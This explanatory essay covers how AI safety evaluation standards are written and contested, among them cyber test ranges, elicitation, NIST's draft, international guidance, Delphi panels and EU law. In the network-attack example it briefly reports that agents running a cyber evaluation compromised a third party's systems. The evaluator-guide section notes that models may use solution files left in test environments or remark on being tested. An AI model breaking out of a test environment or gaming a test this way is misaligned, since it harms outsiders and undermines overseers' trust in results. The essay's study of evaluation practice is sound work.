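# How standards for AI safety evaluations are set, change and spread between organisations

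## What a standard for an AI safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour, or the strength of its safeguards. Companies that build AI models run these tests before release and use the results to decide whether a model needs stricter protections and what to tell governments and the public. An evaluation standard is any norm people use to judge whether such a test was good enough to rely on. Some standards are codified, meaning that someone outside the group can read and apply them, such as a rule that every test must include at least ten attempts. Others are tacit, such as an experienced tester's sense that a failed run looks wrong.

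Several kinds of organisation are involved in these standards. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described this arrangement as "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Third-party evaluators, such as Apollo Research and METR, test models but are neither the developer nor its customer. Some governments have institutes that do similar work, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish agreed procedures for whole industries. Regulators enforce the law. In the EU, the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to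 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Organisations use the word "standard" for three different things in AI safety evaluation. A quality standard governs how evaluators carry out a test, including which tasks they use, how many attempts the model gets, and how much effort they put into drawing out its best work. It protects validity, the degree to which a test's result supports the conclusion people draw from it. A threshold is the result at which a developer's policy or a law requires some action, such as stronger safeguards. A reporting standard specifies what the evaluator must disclose, and to whom.

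### A network attack in a test range

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can carry out a multi-step attack on a computer network. It builds a test range of simulated machines with no connection to the outside world. The developer, the model and their results are invented, but the comparisons with them are real.

The invented developer first writes that the model would be dangerous if it could take over a mid-sized company's network, starting from one compromised laptop, with no person directing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which that company tests its models, describes dangerous capabilities in a similar way at two levels. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the High level by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical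 systems without human help. Descriptions like these are a first version of a threshold, and they can be vague. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High level for cyber "pretty vague". The invented developer therefore specifies that two complete takeovers in ten attempts will trigger stronger safeguards.

The evaluator next chooses the tasks, and quality standards guide that choice. One low-effort option is the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle in which the model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string. The UK's AI Security Institute used such puzzles on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open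 set of test ranges, makes the same argument. The institute's own range has 32 steps, compared with 24 in the invented one, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours.

Tasks can also fail because the answers have leaked into the model's training data, which testers call contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of preparing the model Astra for release, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits from known vulnerabilities. The score was weak evidence on its own, because a model that had memorised the answers could also have earned it. OpenAI's staff worried about contamination and built a new set of tasks from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently.

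Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Without it, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. OpenAI commits to testing at the highest-capability settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model plan and use tools). It still treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has a similar rule. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the capabilities of potential misusers.

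This step can change an evaluation's conclusion. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated ranges and varies how much information about the task the attacking model receives. One model, Kimi-K3, completed 15.4% of attacks at the lowest information level, 20.1% at the second and 55.7% at the third. If the threshold were 30%, the model would be judged safe at the first two levels and dangerous at the third. The right level depends on the harm the developer wrote down at the start, since an attacker with inside knowledge is a different threat from an outsider.

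The harness then runs the ten attempts. It is the software that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools, and records and scores what it does. Ten attempts is a small sample, and *AgentCyberRange* reports that models behave unstably across repeated runs. If the invented model's true rate of complete takeover is 20%, exactly the developer's threshold, it will still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and so fall below the threshold. More attempts would help, and so would a safety margin, such as acting at one success instead of two. A framework text from METR (2025), keyed to the EU's Code, lists safety margins alongside reproducibility, internal validity (the result is sound for the test as run) and external validity (the result holds outside the test).

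The token budget for each attempt also matters. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. The range, the simulated network used for the test, also has to contain the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that agents running a cyber evaluation compromised a third party's systems in the 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

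Grading looks mechanical here, since the model either controls the network at the end or does not. There is still a choice to make. *RangeFactory* uses two scores. End-to-end success is the share of runs that reach the final objective. Chain progress takes the deepest verified step in each run, $d_i$, divides it by the length of the chain, $L_i$, and averages over the $N$ runs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i}{L_i}$$

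Partial progress and full success can give very different impressions. Mythos Preview finished the institute's range in 3 of 10 attempts, but on average it completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). The invented model finishes once in ten attempts, which is below the developer's threshold, but averages 15 of 24 steps. The average may be more worrying if a human attacker could supply the missing steps.

The developer's staff then read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did in each run. They find that in three of the nine failures a login server in the range had crashed, so no attacker could have gone further. They repeat those three runs on a working range. One succeeds, which raises the tally to two in ten, and the model reaches the threshold. The threshold has not changed, but the outcome has, because a quality standard requires staff to discard and repeat runs spoiled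 by faulty equipment.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, built to test attacks on industrial control technology. The AI Security Institute declined to conclude that Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish a report covering the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each category and the reasoning behind the release decision, though it may redact or summarise. A useful report on the invented test would add the token budget, the refusal setting, the three repeated runs and what the range lacked. The AI Security Institute reported that its own ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Likewise, the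 invented model's two takeovers of an undefended network do not establish that it can beat "reasonably hardened targets".

The decision comes last. Under the developer's own rule, a result of two in ten means stronger safeguards. Real decisions can be much less straightforward. At OpenAI, automated tests have "indicative thresholds", but an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and the company's leadership makes the final decision. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more testing that included expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Similar scores can also lead to different actions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)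 cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet the two launches went differently.

### Meeting one standard and failing another

Small changes to the example show that a developer can meet one of the three kinds of standard and fail another. Suppose the developer had allowed only 5 million tokens per attempt, used a version of the model that often refused, recorded no takeovers, and published all these settings. Its reporting would be exemplary, but the test would be poor, because a result below the threshold would mainly show that the developer had not tried very hard to get the model to succeed.

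Suppose the developer ran the careful version, found two takeovers, added the safeguards, and published only one sentence saying it had followed its policy. The test was sound and the developer acted on the threshold, but an outsider reading that sentence could not tell it from the careless developer.

A threshold can also exist without an agreed test for it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covers a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to include limits on superhuman capability in shared safety standards. The company favours basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, in combination with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI's published values come from internal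 code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A developer could therefore set a precise perplexity limit without anyone else being able to check whether a model had crossed it.

### Benchmarks, policies, laws and formal standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the collection of ranges in *RangeFactory*. It doesn't determine how many attempts are enough or what score should cause alarm, and an evaluator can run an excellent benchmark badly.

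A company policy such as OpenAI's framework contains all three kinds of standard: elicitation rules, the High and Critical levels, and promises of disclosure. The company can also change the policy on its own. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it, but it may leave the technical content open. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them according to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but its first paragraph does not name the protocols. The Code of Practice supplies some of the missing detail, though developers can show compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate the norms that will shape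 expectations worldwide.

A formal technical standard is narrower than an evaluation standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts in the subject develop and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes. The invented developer's two-in-ten rule is an evaluation standard but is far from being a formal technical one.

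### Evaluations standing in for standards

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that companies and governments invoke AI evaluations as if they were formal standards, although the evaluations lack what gives formal standards their authority. ISO has voting rules, balanced representation of the affected groups and procedures for handling opposing views. Even the Internet Engineering Task Force seeks at least "rough consensus". Abdu and Jacobs write that people in other technical fields agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it, whereas in AI the evaluation comes first and takes the standard's place.

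They argue that when an evaluation is treated as a standard, whoever made it looks like a qualified standard-setter, and authority passes from regulators and from experts in consumer protection or civil rights to the companies that build the models. Because there is little agreement on what a good evaluation is, a company can also choose whichever one suits it. The invented developer fits this account, since it picked the range, the ten attempts and the two-in-ten line without consulting anybody.

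Abdu and Jacobs's evidence is mostly rhetoric: OpenAI's web pages on safety, Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the mission statements of government institutes. This is good evidence of how people talk about evaluations, but weaker evidence that such talk has led any regulator to accept a bad test. Many of the examples also concern bias, elections or child safety, where disputes over values are more obvious than in a network attack. Abdu and Jacobs concede that formal standards have also served as marketing, that critics have long complained of industry's influence in writing them, and that making evaluations more like standards would not solve the problem.

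The best reply is that a young field has to start from working practice, because a committee cannot agree on a procedure that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* placed the field at that stage in early 2024. It cited findings that small changes in prompt format could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also compared evaluation with aviation, which began with pioneers who shared few rules, relied on informal agreement between about 1920 and 1950, and had enforced standards backed by statistics after about 1960. In May 2025, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* gathered practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other fields, but still described them as preliminary. The EU's duty to follow "standardised protocols" took effect three months later.

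A formal standard settled in 2024 around capture-the-flag puzzles would have been out of date before most developers had adopted it. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. The institute already expects cyber ranges without defenders to become so easy that they no longer distinguish the strongest models.

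But the reply explains only why practice comes first, not who should make the decisions in the meantime. Amodei testified that the science of testing AI systems is immature, which Abdu and Jacobs read as a case for funding more research and delaying regulation. Aviation is an awkward precedent for delay, because the United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, near the start of Apollo's middle period and decades before the statistics were available. Testing can improve some of the invented developer's choices, such as the number of attempts and the size of the token budget. But more practice at running ranges will not settle whether two takeovers in ten are too many, because that depends on how much risk other people should bear.

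## How standards are written: expert panels, government drafts, industry groups and law

According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), no standards existed at the end of 2024 to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI, even though the EU AI Act already required such evaluations for the riskiest models. The paper proposed a taskforce to write some.

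Since then, people have written standards in four ways. Government agencies publish drafts for comment, researchers poll expert panels, companies and evaluators publish through their own associations, and legislators and regulators write requirements into law. Different people have a say in each case, and only law can force an unwilling developer to comply.

### A government draft: NIST AI 800-2

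On 30 January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. In these evaluations, software rather than a person scores each answer. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced the draft, drawing on its experience of testing new models with leading US AI companies. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the intended readers are mainly technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, and adoption is voluntary.

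The draft has a glossary and three sections, which follow the order of an evaluation. Evaluators first define the evaluation's purpose and choose benchmarks that suit it. They then design a protocol (the full set of procedures for running the test), run it, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results statistically, share the details and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. CAISI also labels some practices, such as releasing transcripts, as "emerging", which lets it write down a norm before the field has agreed on it. It asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging.

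Anyone could send comments by email until 31 March 2026. CAISI did not plan to publish them, so outsiders may struggle to tell which objections changed the text and which CAISI ignored. Some commenters published their own letters, and two of them read the draft very differently.

In one letter, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents liked the draft's three-part structure but thought the draft focused too much on accuracy. Two agents can both succeed 70% of the time, for example, even if one always completes the same seven tasks in ten and always fails the other three, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. If each task has to go right five times in a row, the predictable agent still completes 70% of the tasks, but the erratic one completes only about 17% ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). A single accuracy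 score cannot distinguish them, although a company could avoid the predictable agent's failures by not giving it the three tasks it fails, which wouldn't work for the erratic one.

The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted evaluators to reword instructions and inject faults to see whether the agent still works. They describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and they were recommending their own framework. But the basic argument for repeated runs is arithmetical, so it does not depend on which benchmarks they chose.

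The other letter came from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups argue that the highest-stakes decisions are those covered in the draft's opening section, about what to measure. NFHA had tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses, and concluded that a well-executed evaluation can miss the most important harms if nobody has set out to look for them. The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for discrimination wherever AI systems are used in high-stakes areas such as housing and lending, and to tell technical staff to involve legal and compliance colleagues.

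NFHA reported that its staff audited the raw data by hand and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also worried that the provider of their model judge (the language model that grades the answers) might withdraw it, which would break the whole test.

The Princeton researchers' request is easier for NIST to grant than NFHA's. NIST can satisfy most of it by asking for more runs and a few more columns in the report. NFHA's main request would have NIST name particular harms that evaluators must look for, which is a political choice as well as a technical one. NIST would face the same difficulty if it were asked to name the dangerous capabilities every developer must test for.

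NIST does not appear to have finalised the document. In July 2026 an international guide for evaluators still linked to the initial public draft and treated it as existing best practice. The draft was therefore shaping other organisations' guidance before NIST had shown how it would respond to critics.

### From a consensus list to an international guide

That guide came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which mostly take part through their AI institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on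 AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT).

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agreed. They appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute:

- Evaluators should specify what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
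- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings.
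- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and test conditions should resemble real use.
- Evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work less well in some of them.

Most of these points seem uncontroversial. The five questions that the Network's members and companies had not settled are more informative: whether every evaluation needs a risk model (a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm), what evaluators should do first when resources are limited, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The invented developer would learn from the agreed points that it should state the purpose and error bars of its network attack test, but not whether ten attempts were enough.

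The members are also governments with interests of their own. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American account of the same list, describes the consensus as "preliminary" and as reflecting many of CAISI's existing efforts. NIST adds that CAISI takes part to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests in the Network.

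The July guide, *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is much more specific. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of capability, so it leaves out many other kinds, including tests of agents. UK AISI announced the guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) after a meeting in Seoul. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced it to Australian readers the next day in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

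Its most concrete advice is about elicitation. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until the score goes up, and then reports that score, the result partly reflects the evaluator's persistence. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. To avoid it, evaluators should split the test items into three separate sets. They explore with a few items (say, two to five), adjust prompts and settings on a tuning set of typically 70–80% of the items, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at while tuning.

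This has a cost. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, the evaluator keeps 25 for the final result, and the model gets about half of them right. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to 10 percentage points for 25 items and 5 points for all 100. The honest estimate would then have a 95% margin of roughly 20 points either way. That is too wide for many decisions about a threshold. The evaluator has swapped a score that is probably too high for one that is very noisy. The Network does call its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of items can tune on a small share of them and keep the rest. But many tests of dangerous capabilities have few items, because each one is expensive to build.

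The Network recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. Identical prompts, however, may be unfair to some models if the purpose is to find out the most each can do. Evaluators who use a model as a judge need to check it against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. The Network also recommends that evaluators decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation can lead them to favour whatever is easy to score automatically.

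Evaluators should start with a small run, give the model several tries at each item, and keep complete logs of both the model and its judge. They should record the model version, the company serving it, the settings, and whether its safeguards were switched on. They should also read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, because a model may have found a solution file left in the test environment or misread the instructions. Transcripts may also contain remarks by the model about being tested, which the Network asks evaluators to report along with the score. The company serving the model may be running a degraded version, so evaluators should compare their early results with the developer's published ones.

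The guide would help a new evaluator a good deal, but it does not rank its recommendations. The Network concedes that it has not yet settled which ones an evaluator with little money should follow first. Individual members have offered their own answers to some of the questions left over from February. France's institute advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform and to run light tests before deeper ones. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets out disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent researchers. In UK AISI's summary, evaluators should be as open as possible but hold back material such as datasets on biological weapons. Each post was published under one country's name, and none has become a joint recommendation.

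### Expert surveys and the Delphi method

Governments in the Network reach agreement by meeting and negotiating, whereas researchers use a Delphi study to look for agreement among experts without bringing them together. RAND developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

The organisers write a list of statements and send it to a panel. Each member rates every statement independently and may give reasons. The organisers then send back the spread of ratings and a summary of the reasons, usually without names, and everyone rates the statements again. Members can still be persuaded by a good argument, but a senior or talkative colleague is less likely to sway the group.

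*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a large recent example of an expert panel, though it covered AI risks rather than evaluation practices. Its 272 experts gave ratings over three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they received histograms of everyone's ratings, the written comments and summaries of those comments.

The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), an issue of a monthly newsletter, reports that an initiative called Evals-Consensus launched "the first consensus guidance" after a Delphi study and a public consultation. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. The newsletter also reports that individuals and organisations around the world signed a supporting statement.

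*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review that helped determine what the panel would vote on. The reviewers searched academic databases for recommendations about AI evaluation, added papers that experts suggested, and followed up citations. Two people took part in the screening decisions, and they asked other experts for feedback to reduce bias. This is a sensible way to draw up a list, but it favours published practices. An unpublished practice would be unlikely to reach the panel unless an expert suggested it, even if every good evaluator followed it.

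By the organisers' count, 121 participants from four groups rated 32 candidate practices over two rounds, and 27 of the practices (84%) reached consensus. The practices also had 109 more detailed sub-items, of which only 73 (67%) reached consensus. The Network's list has a similar pattern, with easy agreement on principles and open questions about the details. Evaluators need those details to know whether a particular test is good enough.

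A result of 27 out of 32 is less impressive if panels rarely reject anything, which may be the case. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), 128 practitioners rated 43 proposed requirements for audits. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", only 6% expressed disagreement, and the researchers classed none of the requirements as challenged. People will usually agree that an auditor should do something that sounds careful, particularly if they do not have to pay for it. Asking them to choose between two such measures on a fixed budget would be more informative.

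Whether experts reach consensus also depends on how it is defined. For some ratings, made on five-point scales, the risk study used a strict definition that required at least 90% of responses to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. If 100 experts rate a practice from 1 to 5, and 55 give it a 4, 40 give it a 5 and 5 give it a 3, every response is within one point of the median, which is 4. But only 55% are exactly on it, so the practice fails. Under a simpler rule that counts every 4 or 5 as agreement, the same practice passes with 95%. Both rules are valid, but the strict one measures whether experts hold the same view, while the simpler one measures whether they approve.

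A pooled percentage can also hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose one of the four groups in the evaluation study had 11 members, all of whom rejected a practice that the other 110 participants accepted. The pooled result would still be 91% in favour. If those 11 had to carry out the practice, or were the people it was meant to protect, their objection would deserve more than 9% of the weight. This is a good reason to look at each group's answers separately before calling something a consensus.

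Even a well-run Delphi study can show only that evaluators think a practice is worthwhile. Someone still has to try the practice to see whether it improves the tests.

Working groups let experts collaborate for longer than a survey does. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has set up one on biological evaluations that will produce voluntary guidance. One of its tasks is to distinguish cases where AI helps a person with little expertise from cases where it extends what a capable person could already do, which call for different tests. For security reasons, the group will not request or exchange benchmark content, evaluation data or model weights.

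### Industry groups

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that develop the most advanced models. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) acknowledges that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on. Its August 2025 report on third-party assessments describes three reasons for a developer to bring in outsiders.

Outsiders may confirm the developer's work, or use different methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds up, which the Forum calls robustness. They may also provide expertise the developer's staff lack, for instance in classified subjects.

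Confirmation can take several forms, which catch different mistakes. Assessors can replicate a test, which the Forum considers most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. They can review the methodology and ask, for example, whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures hacking ability or just skill at puzzles. They can review the whole argument from the results to the decision, looking for errors such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Replicating the invented network test might well have exposed its crashed login server, which a methodology review would have missed because the design was fine and the fault occurred only during the run.

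The Frontier Model Forum describes the contents of its report as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and says such standards did not yet exist. Its members differ in how they use outside assessors.

The report leaves a lot to the developer. According to the Forum, developers may bring in assessors at whatever times and depths are most likely to produce useful information, and a targeted check may be enough for a model that is far from any critical threshold. This avoids spending months auditing a harmless model, but the developer's own tests usually establish how far away the threshold is. If the developer puts too little effort into elicitation, the model will look safer than it is and may get the lighter check when outside scrutiny is most needed.

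Evaluators also have an association, the AI Evaluator Forum, which in 2025 published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio among the forum's founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The standard mostly concerns the relationship between evaluator and developer, so it governs who may test and on what terms more than how they should test.

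In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies, the association AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. The signatories say frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them in a way that depends on what they find. They also want several evaluation organisations to work in each company and be free to say where they disagree.

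Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has glaring loopholes. By his reading, its check on employment does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns part of it, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

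A gap in a rule does not prove that any evaluator has softened a finding, and most of these gaps could be closed fairly easily by adding to the list of things to disclose or forbid. Future access is a harder problem. As long as developers choose who tests their models, evaluators have some reason to stay on good terms with them, even if they disclose the relationship.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed attempt to give legal weight to standards for evaluation quality. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code also requires evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation.

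Roughly speaking, internal validity in the invented network attack test would require the developer to show that its result reflects what the model can do, not a crashed server or a leaked answer. External validity would require reasons to think that success in the test range is evidence of what the model could do on real networks, which is difficult if the range has no defenders. Reproducibility would require another team to get about the same result with the same model version, harness and settings.

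These requirements are demanding but leave the developer many decisions. "Reproducible" does not specify the number of attempts, and "externally valid" does not specify how realistic a test range must be. Two competent developers could run quite different tests and both claim to comply.

Formal standards could eventually fill in such details. Article 55 of the AI Act allows providers to rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard, written by European standards bodies at the Commission's request, is published. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers. Formal standards already supply some vocabulary. NIST, for example, takes its definition of reliability from a 2022 technical specification by ISO and its sister body, the IEC. But there is little sign of a formal standard for testing dangerous capabilities. In July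 2026, the Network cited the Code for a requirement on validity. Two months later, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described outside evaluators as still lacking uniform rules.

Officials have meanwhile paid a lot of attention to the evaluators themselves. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence external evaluators should have, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to report in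 November on whether the state should define an adequate audit.

It makes some sense for legislatures to start by regulating evaluators, because they can forbid an auditor from owning shares in the company it audits without understanding token budgets. But an honest and independent evaluator can still run a bad test, and a registry will not reveal that.

At the federal level, the US has relied on promises from companies. According to NPR, six companies signed a White House document in September 2026 pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

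### Speed, legitimacy, expertise and conflicts of interest

None of these routes is very fast compared with the pace at which new models appear. The three rounds of the AI risk study took about three months, not counting preparation and analysis. The Network took about seven months after its San Diego meeting to finish a guide, and it has yet to cover agents. NIST's draft was still a draft about six months after it appeared. An industry association can publish as soon as its members agree on a text, which may be one reason such texts contain few firm commitments. Legislators can act before a standard exists, as the EU did when it required developers to follow protocols that nobody had yet agreed on. This put pressure on developers to work out the details, but it also means they can have a legal duty whose content is partly unknown.

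Legitimacy is a separate question that depends partly on the balanced representation Abdu and Jacobs ask for. Anyone, including housing advocates, can take part in NIST's process, but they get no vote. The Network's ten members make its decisions, and most of the world's governments don't belong to it. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies whose work is being examined. A Delphi study at least measures how much its panellists disagree and can show where, but its organisers choose the panel. Elected legislators have the strongest claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but they are the least likely of these groups to know technical details such as how many attempts a test needs.

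Developers and a small number of outside evaluators have much of the expertise, because they have had access to the strongest models before release, but even they are unsure of a great deal. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that testing systems made up of several agents is "a mess". A detailed standard written now is likely to get some of it wrong, which is a reason to prefer documents that are easy to change, such as NIST's guidance, over putting numbers into a statute.

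Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid, since excluding everyone with ties to the industry would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests. CAISI learned much of what is in its draft by working with the companies. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that even independent evaluators sign contracts with the developers they assess.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes managing these ties instead of banning them. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Auditors would also define their own criteria rather than only check the methods the company had chosen, which goes well beyond the confirmation that the Frontier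 Model Forum describes. A cooling-off period would close one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, but the field has few qualified people, and some of them would have to spend that period doing other work.

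## Written rules and unwritten know-how

The International Network's July guide advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs. A newcomer who follows this advice still has to know which of several thousand pages to read closely. Experienced evaluators often know this without having written it down. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

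The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the procedure they follow. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose early research was on how laboratories learned to build a new type of laser, sorts such knowledge by why people are unable to state it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

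Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Perhaps nobody has asked them, or, as the blog Commoncog notes in its summary of Collins, they may prefer to keep it to themselves. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle, lies in the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part, as they acquire the rules of their language. A cyclist in traffic needs both balance and a sense of what other road users expect.

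Much of the know-how that evaluators leave unwritten is relational, meaning that it could be written down. For example, an evaluator who has learned that a certain test harness cuts off slow commands could explain this in a paragraph. Sometimes evaluators withhold details deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the system prompt it used in one set of cyber tests but withholds the exact wording, because publishing it might affect the validity of future tests.

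Collective knowledge matters when evaluators decide what counts as cheating, harm or a realistic attack, because the answer depends on what other people would accept. Somatic knowledge matters least because evaluation is desk work, although a practised ability to spot strange passages might count as somatic.

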